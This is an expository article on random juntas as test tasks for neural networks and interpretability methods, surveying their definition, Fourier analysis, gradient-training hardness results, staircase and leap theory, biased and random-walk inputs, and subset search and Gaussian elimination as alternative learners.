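# Random junta functions as test tasks for neural networks and interpretability methods

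## What a random junta is and why researchers use one

A junta is a function of many inputs whose value depends on only a few of them. The name comes from the political term for a small group that rules a country. In computer science, the inputs and the output are usually bits. For example, a function might take a string of 40 bits and return one bit that depends on only four of them. A learner given only a list of input strings and their outputs then has to work out which four bits matter and how they determine the output.

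Researchers generate juntas at random and use them as test tasks. They train a neural network or other learning algorithm on examples from a junta, then compare what it learned with the junta itself. They also use juntas to check interpretability methods, which try to explain what a trained network computes internally. In *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) compared their logic-based training method with ordinary neural networks on random juntas.

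### Definitions and the recipe

Let n be the number of input bits, k the number of bits the function may depend on, and T the number of training examples. A bit is relevant if flipping only that bit changes the output for at least one input. The support is the set of relevant bits, and a k-junta is a function whose support has at most k bits. Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio's *Learning functions of k relevant variables* describes a junta by a set of positions and a truth table that lists one output for every setting of the bits in those positions. Since k bits have 2^k settings, the table has 2^k rows regardless of n.

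The recipe for a random junta draws each ingredient by chance:

1. Pick k of the n positions at random.
2. Flip a fair coin for each of the 2^k rows of the truth table and enter the result as that row's output.

Both steps appear in *Open problem*, a short 2003 note by the learning theorist Avrim Blum. Blum remarks that choosing the positions at random loses no generality, because an algorithm could shuffle the bits itself. To make a training set, the experimenter draws T input strings, choosing each bit by a fair coin flip, and labels each string with the junta's output. Some experimenters then deliberately corrupt a fraction of the labels. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues trained networks on ten juntas with 10% noise in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022).

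Because the table is filled by coin flips, a position chosen in step 1 can turn out to be irrelevant. The rows of the table form 2^(k−1) pairs that differ only in that position's bit, and the bit is irrelevant if the two outputs agree in every pair. This happens with probability 1/4 for k = 2, 1/16 for k = 3 and 1 in 65,536 for k = 5. Of the 256 possible tables on three bits, 38 (about 15%) leave out at least one of the three. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, warn that in a more general setting, too, the output may not depend on some of the chosen coordinates, and no learner can then identify them. An experimenter with small k should therefore compute the true support after the draw, so that a method isn't penalized for correctly ignoring an irrelevant bit.

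The recipe also limits how well any learner can do. Suppose a learner already knows the k drawn positions and only has to fill in the table. It copies the output for every row that occurs among its examples, and for a missing row it can only guess, since the output there was an independent coin flip. A given row is missing from T examples with probability (1 − 2^−k)^T, so with clean labels the expected accuracy is

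1 − ½ (1 − 2^−k)^T.

This number is the known-support ceiling. It is about 96.5% for k = 3 and T = 20, but only about 81% for k = 10 and T = 1,000. A network that scores 80% on the second task is therefore close to the best average accuracy any method could reach over many random tables.

### An example with three relevant bits

Take n = 10 and let the relevant bits be a, b and c, sitting in any three of the ten positions. The truth table is:

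| a b c | Output | Parity of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 |

The other seven bits can take any value, so each row stands for 128 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The last column gives the parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the chosen bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The example matches the parity in every row except 101.

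The influence of a bit is the probability, over a random input, that flipping it changes the output. Four pairs of rows differ only in a. The output changes between 000 and 100, 010 and 110, and 011 and 111, but not between 001 and 101, so the influence of a is 3/4. Bits b and c also have influence 3/4, because each has one pair where the output stays the same (101 and 111 for b, 100 and 101 for c). The seven remaining bits have influence 0.

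The sensitivity is the sum of the influences of all bits, here 9/4. Bhattamishra and colleagues divide this by n to compare inputs of different lengths, which would give 0.225. A k-junta's sensitivity is at most k. If each entry in the table is a coin flip, the outputs of any two neighbouring rows differ with probability 1/2, so the average influence of a drawn bit is 1/2 and the average sensitivity is k/2. The example, at 9/4 against an average of 3/2, is more sensitive than most.

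A finer description comes from the Fourier expansion. Write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, for inputs and outputs alike. The parity of a set of bits is then simply their product. The Fourier coefficient of a set is the average, over all inputs, of the output times that product. In other words it is the correlation between the function and one particular parity: 1 if they always agree, −1 if they always disagree, 0 if they agree exactly half the time. The example agrees with the three-way parity on seven rows and disagrees on one, which gives (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75. It agrees with the bit a alone on five rows and disagrees on three, which gives 0.25. Doing this for all eight subsets yields

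f = −0.25 + 0.25a − 0.25b + 0.25c + 0.25ab − 0.25ac + 0.25bc + 0.75abc.

The constant −0.25 is the coefficient of the empty set, and it is negative because the output is 1 slightly more often than 0 (in five rows out of eight). Every Boolean function has exactly one such expansion. The squared coefficients sum to 1, and the squared coefficients of the terms that contain a given bit sum to that bit's influence. For a, this sum is 3 × 0.0625 + 0.5625, which is again 3/4. Any set that contains an irrelevant bit has coefficient 0, so anyone who could compute the whole expansion could read the support from it.

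Now compare the pure parity of the same three bits.

| | Example | Pure parity |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of each relevant bit | 3/4 | 1 |
| Sensitivity | 9/4 | 3 |
| Coefficient of each single bit | ±0.25 | 0 |
| Coefficient of each pair | ±0.25 | 0 |
| Coefficient of the triple | 0.75 | 1 |

The single-bit row shows the difference that matters in practice. In the example, the output is 1 on three quarters of the inputs with a = 1 and on half of those with a = 0. A tally over a couple of hundred examples would probably reveal a, then b, then c. With pure parity, the output is 1 exactly half the time whatever a is, and fixing two of the bits does not change this. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) explains that a learner searching for the relevant set therefore gets no information about how close its guess is, because all wrong guesses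 give the same result.

For this reason, sparse parity, the parity of k out of n bits, has become the standard hard case, whereas Blum observes that most tables filled at random are easy to learn. The size of the coefficients explains part of this difference. In a random table on k bits, a typical coefficient is around 2^(−k/2), or about 0.03 for k = 10. A ten-bit parity with one row flipped, a larger version of the example above, has single-bit coefficients of only 0.002. The three-bit example is easy, although it resembles parity, because the flipped row is one of only eight and so produces much larger single-bit coefficients.

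### The relevant-features problem

The junta began as a way to think about irrelevant information. In November 1994, the artificial intelligence society AAAI held a symposium on relevance in New Orleans. Its *Call for Participation* (1994) noted that a learning system fails with too little information, but that too much can also make it slower and less accurate. Mossel and colleagues credit Blum's paper for that symposium and a 1997 survey by Blum and Pat Langley with proposing the junta as a clean formulation of the problem. They give the example of data points that are long DNA sequences, each labeled with a property that depends on a small active part of the sequence. Nobody knows in advance which part that is.

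The problem's exact origin is a little unclear. Richard Lipton, a theorist who wrote with Blum on a related problem in 1993, recalled in *The Junta Problem* (2009) that people had known the question for years before it got its "flashy name", and that he still thought of it as Blum's problem. When he asked, Blum told him that Lisa Hellerstein had also been involved at the beginning. Mossel and colleagues took the word junta from a 2002 paper by Eldar Fischer and others about a related task, testing whether a given function is a junta.

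Theorists cared about the question partly because other questions depend on it. Any k-junta can be written as a decision tree of depth k, so a fast method for learning decision trees would have to be fast on juntas too. Blum offered cash for progress, up to $1,000 for a fast algorithm at quite small k. In his note, he also proposed what is essentially the random-junta test. Since anyone can sample target functions from a fixed distribution, he suggested using such distributions to test heuristics, meaning methods that might work well without a proof.

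Blum's own candidate for the challenge was a specific function that splits the relevant bits into two groups, takes the parity of one and the majority vote of the other, and returns 1 when the two results differ. Only the positions of the relevant bits were random. Experimenters who choose the truth table's outputs at random are using the case that Blum set aside as easy, so success on it shows less than success on his function would.

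### The networks and how they learn

Most learners in this literature are one of two kinds of neural network. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer before it, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer receives all n bits at once. In one set of experiments, Cornacchia and Mossel used an MLP with 100 input bits and a single layer of 100 units before the output.

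A transformer, the design used in current language models, treats the input as a sequence. It turns each bit into a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer updates every vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions. The weights, called attention, depend on the vectors themselves. Bhattamishra and colleagues add one token to the bit string and compute the final answer from that token's output vector.

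Gradient training works in the same way for both designs. The weights start at random values. The experimenter picks a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and the computer works out for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. It averages this gradient over a batch of examples and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

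new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient.

Stochastic gradient descent repeats this step many times with fresh or reshuffled batches. For the small MLP above, with 1,024 examples per batch, one step takes about ten million operations by Cornacchia and Mossel's formula. That is tiny by present standards, so researchers can repeat such experiments over many targets and random starting points.

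If an MLP ends up relying on the right three bits out of ten, it must do so through many small changes to its weights. This kind of change is called feature learning when it makes the directions that matter for the task stand out in the network's internal representation. The training procedure doesn't list candidate subsets of bits or fill in a truth table. Structured learners are designed to take similar steps. They include decision trees, searches over subsets, and logic minimizers, which look for a short formula that fits the examples.

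### Reasons for using random juntas

Researchers use random juntas mainly because they know the correct output for every input and which variables determine it. For n = 10, they can run the trained network on all 1,024 inputs and count its mistakes. For larger n, they can estimate what Ghoukasian and Kratsios call the truth-table error, the probability of a wrong output on a uniformly random input, to any precision by sampling enough inputs. Real data sets rarely allow this, because their labels contain an unknown number of errors and usually nobody knows for certain which variables matter.

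Researchers can also set the difficulty easily. Raising n adds irrelevant bits without changing the function, while raising k by one doubles the size of the truth table. T controls how much of the table the examples cover, and label noise penalizes a learner that only memorizes. One test by Bhattamishra and colleagues used parity with n = 40 and k = 4, which leaves 91,390 possible sets of four bits but only 16 rows to fill in once the set is known, so the task is almost entirely a search for the right inputs. A junta with n = 12 and k = 10 would have 66 possible sets and 1,024 rows, so the difficulty would be mostly in learning the table.

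Researchers can draw a new target for every run, since at n = 40 and k = 4 there are about six billion combinations of positions and truth table. This matters for models trained on large amounts of public text, which may have memorized the questions and answers of a published benchmark. They cannot have memorized a truth table drawn after their training, though that training may well have covered the general idea of a junta.

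Finally, researchers can compare a network's results with theory. The known-support ceiling is the limit on accuracy, and three decades of work in learning theory give bounds on how much computation various methods need. When a network fails, an experimenter can use this theory to consider whether every method of that type would have failed, a question that can't be answered for most natural tasks.

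### Prediction, support recovery and explanation

Researchers who test a network on a random junta need separate measurements for three claims: that the network predicts well, that it found the right inputs, and that a given explanation of its internals is correct.

Kohavi and John (1997), whose goal was accuracy on unseen data, showed several problems where identifying the relevant features is not the same as maximizing that accuracy. Juntas provide simple examples of the difference. If a function returns 1 only when ten particular bits are all 1, a learner that always answers 0 is right on 1,023 of every 1,024 inputs without having identified any of those bits. Conversely, a learner that knows all ten positions of a random junta but has only 1,000 examples reaches only about 81% accuracy.

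A bit's influence limits how accurate a network can be without using that bit. If a network's output doesn't depend on a relevant bit, then for every pair of inputs on which flipping that bit changes the true output, the network must be wrong on one of the two. Its error is therefore at least half the bit's influence. In the three-bit example, this minimum error is 3/8, so any network with accuracy above 62.5% must use a, b and c. Random juntas have influences near 1/2, so their threshold is around 75%. High accuracy on a random junta is therefore decent evidence that the network uses all the relevant bits. It is weaker evidence that the network uses no irrelevant ones, because a network can be 99% accurate and still let an irrelevant bit change its output on the remaining 1% of inputs.

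Joshi and colleagues define success as support recovery, meaning that the learner must return exactly the set of relevant inputs. They use this definition because finding these inputs gets harder as n grows, while the work that remains afterwards does not depend on n. The definition suits theory well, but a trained network does not return a set. Researchers have to measure how strongly its output reacts to each bit and then choose a cut-off, so the result depends partly on that choice.

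Ghoukasian and Kratsios score predictions, although they worry that gradient-trained networks may fit their data, or exploit shortcuts in it, without recovering the underlying rule. An explanation of a network's internals covers more than either score measures. Suppose two networks both compute the three-bit example correctly. One might compute the parity of a, b and c and then correct the result for 101. The other might check whether the input matches any of the five rows with output 1. They have the same truth table, and therefore the same support, influences and Fourier coefficients. An interpretability method that reports "this network uses a, b and c" is right about both, but it has recovered only the support. To test whether the method can distinguish the two networks, the experimenter needs to know how each one does the computation, which cannot be determined from the junta alone.

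## What proofs say about gradient training on juntas

Gradient training gets its information about a target function from averages over batches of examples. Learning theorists have proved that, for parity, any method limited to such averages learns almost nothing until it has searched through the possible sets of bits. These proofs apply only to some juntas, and usually not to one whose truth table is filled by coin flips, so they don't imply that networks should struggle with juntas in general.

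### The statistical-query bound

In Michael Kearns's statistical-query model, the learner chooses a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over all inputs. This answer may be off by up to τ, the tolerance. The learner never sees individual examples. Gradients fit this model because the gradient for each weight is an average of some function of the input and label. Joshi and colleagues count one query per weight for each gradient computation.

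The argument against parity has five steps. Write all bits as +1 and −1 again.

1. Every query about a two-valued label y comes down to a correlation. Any function of x and y has the form A(x) + y·B(x), and the learner can average A(x) without any labels. The only news is the average of y·B(x), the correlation between the target and B.
2. Parities over different sets have zero correlation. The product of abc and abd is cd, because a² and b² are both 1, and cd averages to 0 over all inputs.
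3. It follows that no function B can correlate well with many parities at once. Its squared correlations with all of them sum to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation of τ or more.
4. Now suppose that the answer to every query is 0. The rules permit this whenever the true correlation is smaller than τ. Each query then eliminates at most 1/τ² candidate sets, and q queries eliminate at most q/τ².
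5. There are C(n, k) possible sets of k bits. The learner can't name the right one until q/τ² is about as large as C(n, k), which grows like n^k when k stays fixed.

In *Learning Juntas* (2003), the conference version of their paper, Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio give the bound as q/τ² ≥ C(n, k) and credit it to Nader Bshouty and Vitaly Feldman. The bound holds for the class of k-juntas because that class contains the k-bit parities.

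Whether the bound matters depends on the number of possible sets. A tolerance of 0.01 is about the accuracy of an average over 10,000 examples, and at that tolerance one query can eliminate up to 10,000 sets. For n = 40 and k = 4 there are 91,390 sets, so the bound requires only ten queries, which is no obstacle. For n = 100 and k = 10 there are about 1.7 × 10^13 sets, and the bound requires about 1.7 billion queries. A network with 10,000 weights makes 10,000 queries per gradient step, so it would need at least 170,000 steps.

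Abbe and Sandon's *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) uses a symmetry argument to show that if a network fails on parities with randomly chosen supports, it also fails on any given parity over a typical support. The argument assumes that the initial weights are random and that no input position gets special treatment, so shuffling the positions changes nothing on average.

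### What the bound means for real gradient descent

The bound concerns learners that see only noisy averages. A computer can quickly identify a parity from slightly more than n individual noise-free examples, because each one is a linear equation, modulo 2, in n unknowns that record which bits belong to the set. For juntas in general, the best known algorithms for uniform inputs take roughly n^(0.7k) and n^(0.6k) time, according to *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025), and whether a much faster one exists is still an open problem.

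Real gradient descent also differs from the model in the kind of error it faces. In step 4 the errors are chosen to mislead the learner, whereas the errors in a real gradient come from random sampling. Joshi and colleagues call the worst-case assumption much more pessimistic. The difference can matter a great deal in contrived cases. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2026) cites a result that gradient descent with small batches can learn parities efficiently on an "emulation network", which has a highly unusual architecture built so that its weight updates carry out some other algorithm. With a batch of one, the gradient depends on a single example, so such a network has access to more than averages. Nobody would train one in practice, but its existence means that the bound can't hold for every network and every batch size.

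Training also usually passes over the same examples many times, which the simplest version of the model doesn't cover. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2024 result that two steps on the same batch with squared loss can extract information beyond correlations with the label. They expect, but do not prove, that ordinary networks trained with repeated passes will still stay within the full statistical-query model.

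A lower bound on the training required does not rule out that a network succeeds after that much training. In the same review of earlier work, Cornacchia and colleagues report proofs that standard shallow networks do learn sparse parities with about as much training as the bound requires. The theory therefore predicts that networks learn parity slowly and that the training required rises steeply with k, but for small n and k it may well be feasible.

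### Staircases and leaps

Parity gives no partial credit, and researchers have worked out how much of it a target must offer before gradient training becomes cheap. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, start from two functions of three bits:

- x1x2x3, the pure parity;
- x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, a "staircase".

Any method with fixed features, such as a kernel method, needs on the order of n³ examples to learn either the staircase or the parity. With gradient training of a two-layer network, a number of examples proportional to n is enough for the staircase but not for the parity. This result holds in the regime the paper covers, where the network is very wide and training makes one pass over the data.

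A rough calculation shows why, using a single hidden unit that computes σ(w·x), where σ is a smooth activation function. Under squared loss, the first gradient step moves the weight w_i in proportion to the average of y · σ′(w·x) · x_i. In the expansion of σ′(w·x) in powers of w·x, the constant term contributes the average of y·x_i, which is the single-bit coefficient of x_i. The linear term contributes w_j times the coefficient of the pair {i, j}, and the quadratic term contributes w_j·w_l times the coefficient of the triple {i, j, l}.

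For the staircase, w_1 has a large gradient from the start because x1 has coefficient 1. Once w_1 is large, the pair term gives w_2 a gradient of size w_1. Once both are large, the triple term gives w_3 a gradient of size w_1·w_2. The pure parity has only the triple term, so the initial gradient on w_1 is proportional to the product of the random starting values of w_2 and w_3. Each is typically around 1/√n, so the gradient is about 1/n. With n = 100 that is 0.01, compared with 1 for the first step of the staircase.

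*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) gives the general version. For a parity of k bits, the initial signal on a relevant bit has size n^(−(k−1)/2), and the signal on an irrelevant bit is smaller by a factor of n. An average over T examples has random error of about 1/√T, so the relevant signal becomes detectable when T reaches roughly n^(k−1). This rough estimate matches the paper's step count, up to logarithmic factors, when each step uses one fresh example. For n = 100, it gives 10,000 steps for three bits and a million for four.

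The 2022 paper turns the staircase idea into a condition on the Fourier expansion. A function has the merged-staircase property if its nonzero terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. The function x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x1x2x3x4 has the property, since the last term adds no new bits. The function x1 + x1x2 + x3x4 does not, because x3x4 adds two new bits wherever it is placed in the order. The condition is necessary for learning with order-n examples in this regime. It is also nearly sufficient, but training gets stuck on certain functions with symmetric coefficients that satisfy it.

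The 2023 paper replaces this yes-or-no condition with a number, the leap. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any one term adds when the nonzero terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. A staircase has leap 1 and a k-bit parity has leap k. For x1 + x1x2x3 + x2x3x4x5x6x7 the leap is 4, because the last term adds x4, x5, x6 and x7 at once. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary fully connected network needs about n^(leap−1) steps, or about n if the leap is 1. Under this conjecture, a parity of 2k bits takes about n^(2k−1) steps, but only about n^(k−1) if the target also contains the parity of the first k of those bits.

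Most of this picture is still a conjecture. The proof covers a class of functions of Gaussian inputs (real numbers instead of bits), a two-layer network and a modified training procedure that trains one layer at a time. For bits, there are simulations and lower bounds for correlation queries. In one simulation with n = 100, the target had terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing the previous one. The network learned the terms one after another, and the test error fell in separate drops with long plateaus between them.

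Joshi and colleagues compare learners that choose each query after seeing earlier answers with learners that fix all their queries in advance, which corresponds roughly to taking a single gradient step. For a four-bit staircase under squared loss, learners that adapt their queries need about n of them, while those that fix them in advance need about n^4. Training can therefore learn the staircase efficiently only because it happens in stages, which makes the staircase a good target for an experiment on feature learning.

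### How the loss function changes the difficulty

The calculation above used squared loss, where the gradient contains the label. Other losses transform the label first. With absolute loss, |output − y|, the gradient depends only on whether the output is above or below the label. Joshi and colleagues showed that changing the loss in this way can reduce the complexity of learning from n³ to n.

Their example is the sum of all four three-way products of four bits,

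y = x1x2x3 + x1x2x4 + x1x3x4 + x2x3x4.

The function has no single-bit or two-bit terms, so its leap is 3. The table groups the 16 settings of the four bits by how many bits equal −1.

| Bits equal to −1 | Settings | Label y | Sign of y | Sum of the four bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | + | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | −2 | − | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | + | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | −4 | − | −4 |

The label times the sum of the bits, averaged over the 16 settings, is (16 − 16 + 0 − 16 + 16)/16 = 0, so squared loss gives no first-order signal. Using the sign of the label instead gives (4 − 8 + 0 − 8 + 4)/16 = −0.5, or −0.125 for each bit. A network that starts with output near 0 and trains on absolute loss therefore gets a signal from all four relevant bits in its first gradient.

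Joshi and colleagues proved that absolute loss always matches the full power of statistical queries in this sense, while squared loss reveals only correlations with the label. They also trained two-layer networks on a version of this function with random coefficients, at n = 100, 300 and 500. Under squared loss, the networks stayed near their starting error for a number of steps that grew faster than n. Under absolute loss, they learned in a number of steps proportional to n.

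This escape requires a label with more than two values. If y is always +1 or −1, every function of y is linear, a + by, so transforming y adds no information. Joshi and colleagues prove that with binary outputs the leap is the same for correlation queries and for statistical queries in general. Switching from squared to absolute loss therefore cannot change the exponent of n for parity or for any random junta made with the usual recipe. It might still change the speed by a constant factor, which could be what an experimenter notices at n = 40.

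### Where random juntas fall

The published theorem on random juntas is a short remark in *Learning Juntas*. Mossel and colleagues credit the observation to Blum and Langley: almost every k-junta is learnable in time polynomial in n and 2^k, because almost every one has a nonzero coefficient on each single bit. Each coefficient is an average of 2^k independent coin flips, one per row of the truth table, with values +1 and −1. It has mean 0 and standard deviation 2^(−k/2), and it is exactly 0 only if the function agrees with the bit on half of the rows. The probability of this is

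C(2^k, 2^(k−1)) / 2^(2^k),

which shrinks in proportion to 2^(−k/2). The chance that any of the k bits has a zero coefficient is at most k times as large, and so it also vanishes as k grows.

The following values are arithmetic from these formulas.

| k | Rows in the table | Typical single-bit coefficient | Probability that it is exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.35 | 27% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.18 | 14% |
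| 8 | 256 | 0.06 | 5% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.03 | 2.5% |

At k = 3, zero coefficients are common, but the network can still detect a bit whose own coefficient is zero through a pair with a nonzero coefficient, once it has found the other bit in that pair. A count of all 256 three-bit tables shows that 218 depend on all three bits. Of these, 184 (84%) have leap 1 and 32 (15%) have leap 2, including the function that returns 1 when all three bits are equal. Only parity and its negation have leap 3. If a table has an odd number of ones, all its Fourier coefficients are nonzero, which gives experimenters a quick check. The three-bit example from the first section has five ones, so all eight of its coefficients are nonzero.

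Mossel and colleagues had in mind an algorithm that tallies correlations, so their result doesn't directly cover neural networks. The 2022 staircase theorem doesn't quite fill this gap, because its guarantee holds only for "generic" coefficients, meaning all but a set of measure zero. The coefficients of a truth table are always multiples of 2^(1−k), so all truth tables together form a set of measure zero, and the theorem could exclude all of them. Joshi and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each input bit a slightly different random step size, which breaks any symmetry between bits. They prove that, with this change, a two-layer network trained one layer at a time learns every leap-1 function, and therefore most random juntas, from a number of examples proportional to n.

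A random junta doesn't need to be learned in stages if all its single-bit coefficients are nonzero. Under the definitions of Joshi and colleagues, a learner can find the support of such a function with about n queries, whether it fixes them in advance or chooses them adaptively. Success on such a function is therefore weak evidence that a network can build one feature on top of another. A staircase would test that better, and parity would be a better test of search.

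These theorems describe how the amount of training needed grows with n, but they leave out how small a coefficient may be. For k = 8, a typical coefficient is 0.0625. The sampling noise in a measured correlation is about 1/√T, which is 0.032 at T = 1,000 and 0.016 at T = 4,000, so a typical coefficient is about two and four times the noise, respectively. But with n = 40 there are 32 irrelevant bits, and the largest of their chance correlations is usually about 2.3 times the noise. At T = 1,000 this is 0.073, which is larger than the typical coefficient. At T = 4,000 it is 0.036, and because the true coefficients vary, over 40% of the relevant bits still have coefficients smaller than that.

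So at these sample sizes the first gradient would probably show some of the eight bits clearly and leave the rest to later steps. Filling in the table is a much smaller problem, because the known-support ceiling is already 99% at T = 1,000. Nearly all of the error above 1% therefore comes from failing to find or use the right bits.

The signal equals the noise when T = 2^k, the number of rows in the table. A learner already needs several times 2^k examples to see most rows, so for a random junta, finding the support takes only modestly more data than filling in the table. With parity, the single-bit signal is zero at every T. Some functions fall in between, such as the ten-bit parity with one flipped row from the first section. Its leap is 1, but its single-bit coefficients are only 0.002, so they don't match the sampling noise until about 260,000 examples. An experimenter who wants to know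 how hard a drawn target is should compute its coefficients as well as its leap.

Monotone juntas, such as AND and majority, are juntas in which changing a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. They also have a dependable first-order signal, because every relevant bit has a nonzero single-bit coefficient. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) lists their learnability as folklore.

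### Biased inputs and curricula

The results so far assume that the input bits are independent fair coin flips, and parity is hard only under assumptions of this kind. If every bit instead has mean μ, the correlation between a k-bit parity and one of its relevant bits is μ^(k−1)·√(1 − μ²), while irrelevant bits still have correlation 0. For k = 3 and μ = 0.5, a mild bias in which 75% of the bits are +1, the correlation is 0.22, which makes the parity about as easy to detect as a typical random junta on four or five fair bits. For k = 8, the same bias gives a correlation of only 0.007, and reaching 0.21 requires μ = 0.9.

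Mossel and colleagues extended this observation to all juntas. If each bit has its own bias, then for almost every choice of biases, every Boolean k-junta has a nonzero correlation with each of its relevant bits. They write each correlation as a polynomial in the biases, show that the polynomial is not identically zero, and conclude that it vanishes only on a set of measure zero.

A nonzero correlation can still be too small to use. The result in *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* (2008), by Jan Arpe and Mossel, has the same limitation. It applies to learning from several data sources, each with its own bias shared by all bits. With k such sources, at least one must give a nonzero correlation between a single bit and the output of any k-junta, but the correlation may be so small that measuring it would take an enormous number of examples.

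Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, draw the mean of each bit at random between −η and η. With high probability, the junta's correlation with a relevant bit is then at least of order η^(k−1) times the square root of that bit's influence. From this they prove that a two-layer ReLU network, trained one layer at a time, learns any k-junta from about n² examples, whatever its leap. Because of the factor η^(k−1), the training needed rises steeply as the bias shrinks or k grows, and at η = 0 the usual hardness returns.

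They also point out that for every fixed choice of biases, some targets remain hard. Their example is a product of terms (x_i − μ_i), which takes real values tailored to those exact biases. This is consistent with the result of Mossel and colleagues, because there are only finitely many Boolean truth tables on k bits, so a single choice of biases can work for all of them.

Cornacchia and colleagues trained a network with 512 hidden units on x1 + x1x2x3 + x1x2x3x4x5x6, with n = 50. With fair bits, the error dropped quickly as the network learned x1, then plateaued. The plateaus gradually disappeared as they raised η from 0 to 0.5.

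A curriculum can be designed to use the same effect. In their 2023 paper on parities, Cornacchia and Mossel change the training distribution over time so that the network sees more informative examples first. Strongly biased inputs help the network find the relevant bits, but most rows of the truth table rarely appear. At μ = 0.9, 95% of the bits are +1, and two thirds of the inputs to an eight-bit parity have all eight relevant bits equal to +1. Switching to uniform inputs afterwards supplies the missing rows once the network has largely found the relevant bits. Cornacchia and colleagues noted in 2025 that the provable benefits of curricula in this line of work are limited to single parities, so these results don't yet provide a general theory for juntas.

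### Inputs from a random walk

The order of the inputs can help even when each input is uniformly random on its own. In their May 2026 paper, Cornacchia and colleagues generate inputs by a random walk in which each step either leaves the current string unchanged or flips one randomly chosen bit. If the label changes between two consecutive strings, the flipped bit must be relevant. Recording these bits reveals the support of a parity in a number of steps roughly proportional to n. *Agnostically Learning Juntas from Random Walks* (2008), also by Arpe and Mossel, already contained an efficient algorithm for learning juntas from such data, even when the labels only approximately follow a junta. That algorithm was combinatorial, and Cornacchia and colleagues asked whether gradient training could pick up the same information without instructions to look for it.

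The proof uses a temporal-difference loss, which compares the change in the network's output from one string to the next with the change in the label. A single gradient step on a large batch sets the first layer, and ordinary squared loss then fits the second. The first step depends on the change in the label multiplied by the change in bit j. For an irrelevant bit, this product is always 0 because flipping the bit doesn't change the label. For a relevant bit of a parity, it is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averages to 0. The step therefore moves the weights on relevant bits in random directions and hardly moves the weights on irrelevant bits, so the support can be identified from the size of the changes but not from their average direction.

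For any fixed k, the total number of examples is proportional to n, up to logarithmic factors. The constant depends on the smallest influence among the relevant bits, which must not be close to 0. Most random juntas meet this condition because their influences are near 1/2.

The paper also proves that the order of the data gives almost no advantage to a network trained with noisy gradients on large batches, using a standard loss that scores one example at a time, because averaging over a long stretch of the walk makes the correlations negligible. However, for a network whose size is proportional to n, the theorem rules out training in time proportional to n only for parities of at least seven bits and batches larger than about n^7. With n = 50, that would be nearly 800 billion examples in each batch.

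Cornacchia and colleagues trained a four-layer MLP on the parity of five out of 50 input bits, with a batch size of one and either a temporal-difference loss or plain squared loss. The network learned nothing significant from independent inputs with either loss, but when trained on random-walk inputs it reached high accuracy on uniformly random test strings with both. No proof yet explains why squared loss succeeds on random-walk inputs with such small batches, where it worked better than the temporal-difference loss in some runs.

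## What proofs say about trees, search and kernels on juntas

The obstacles in the previous section apply to gradient training, and other learners have different ones. Parity is not especially hard for a search over subsets. Gaussian elimination solves parities of any size but fails on most other juntas, while a greedy decision tree generally fails on parities but learns most other juntas. How a network compares with "a structured method" therefore depends a good deal on the method.

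### Exhaustive subset search

The simplest structured learner tries every set of k bits. For each set, it groups the training examples by their values on those bits and checks whether any group contains conflicting labels. With clean labels, the true set never has a conflict, but a wrong set usually does, given enough examples. The learner keeps the set without conflicts and reads the truth table from the data.

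The search time depends mainly on the number of sets. There are 6,435 sets for n = 15 and k = 8, and 490,314 for n = 23 and k = 8. An ordinary computer can handle both cases easily. For n = 100 and k = 10, the search would take 200 days at a million sets per second.

Search needs few examples. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues) puts the statistical limit for a k-bit parity at about k log n examples. A random junta needs more if the learner must allow for any truth table, because two examples can contradict each other only if they fall in the same row of the candidate table.

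In the earlier example with n = 15 and k = 8, the hardest sets to rule out are the 56 near misses, which contain seven of the relevant bits and one irrelevant bit. Averaged over random tables, about one near miss survives at T = 100, but only about 0.015 at T = 150. With 150 examples, the search therefore returns only the true set in roughly 98% of draws. The known-support ceiling is then 72%, so the learner can find the support before it has seen most of the table. The single-bit tallies in the previous section, for n = 40, still missed many of the relevant bits at T = 4,000.

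Label noise creates contradictions in the true set too, so the learner has to count the minority labels in each group and choose the set with the fewest. This takes more examples, but the number of sets to check stays the same.

### Gaussian elimination and label noise

If the target is a parity, Gaussian elimination can find it without a search over sets, by solving the linear equations described in the previous section. This takes about n³ steps whatever the value of k, so a 50-bit parity takes as many steps as a three-bit one. For n = 100, that is about a million steps, and with 110 random examples the solution is unique more than 99.9% of the time.

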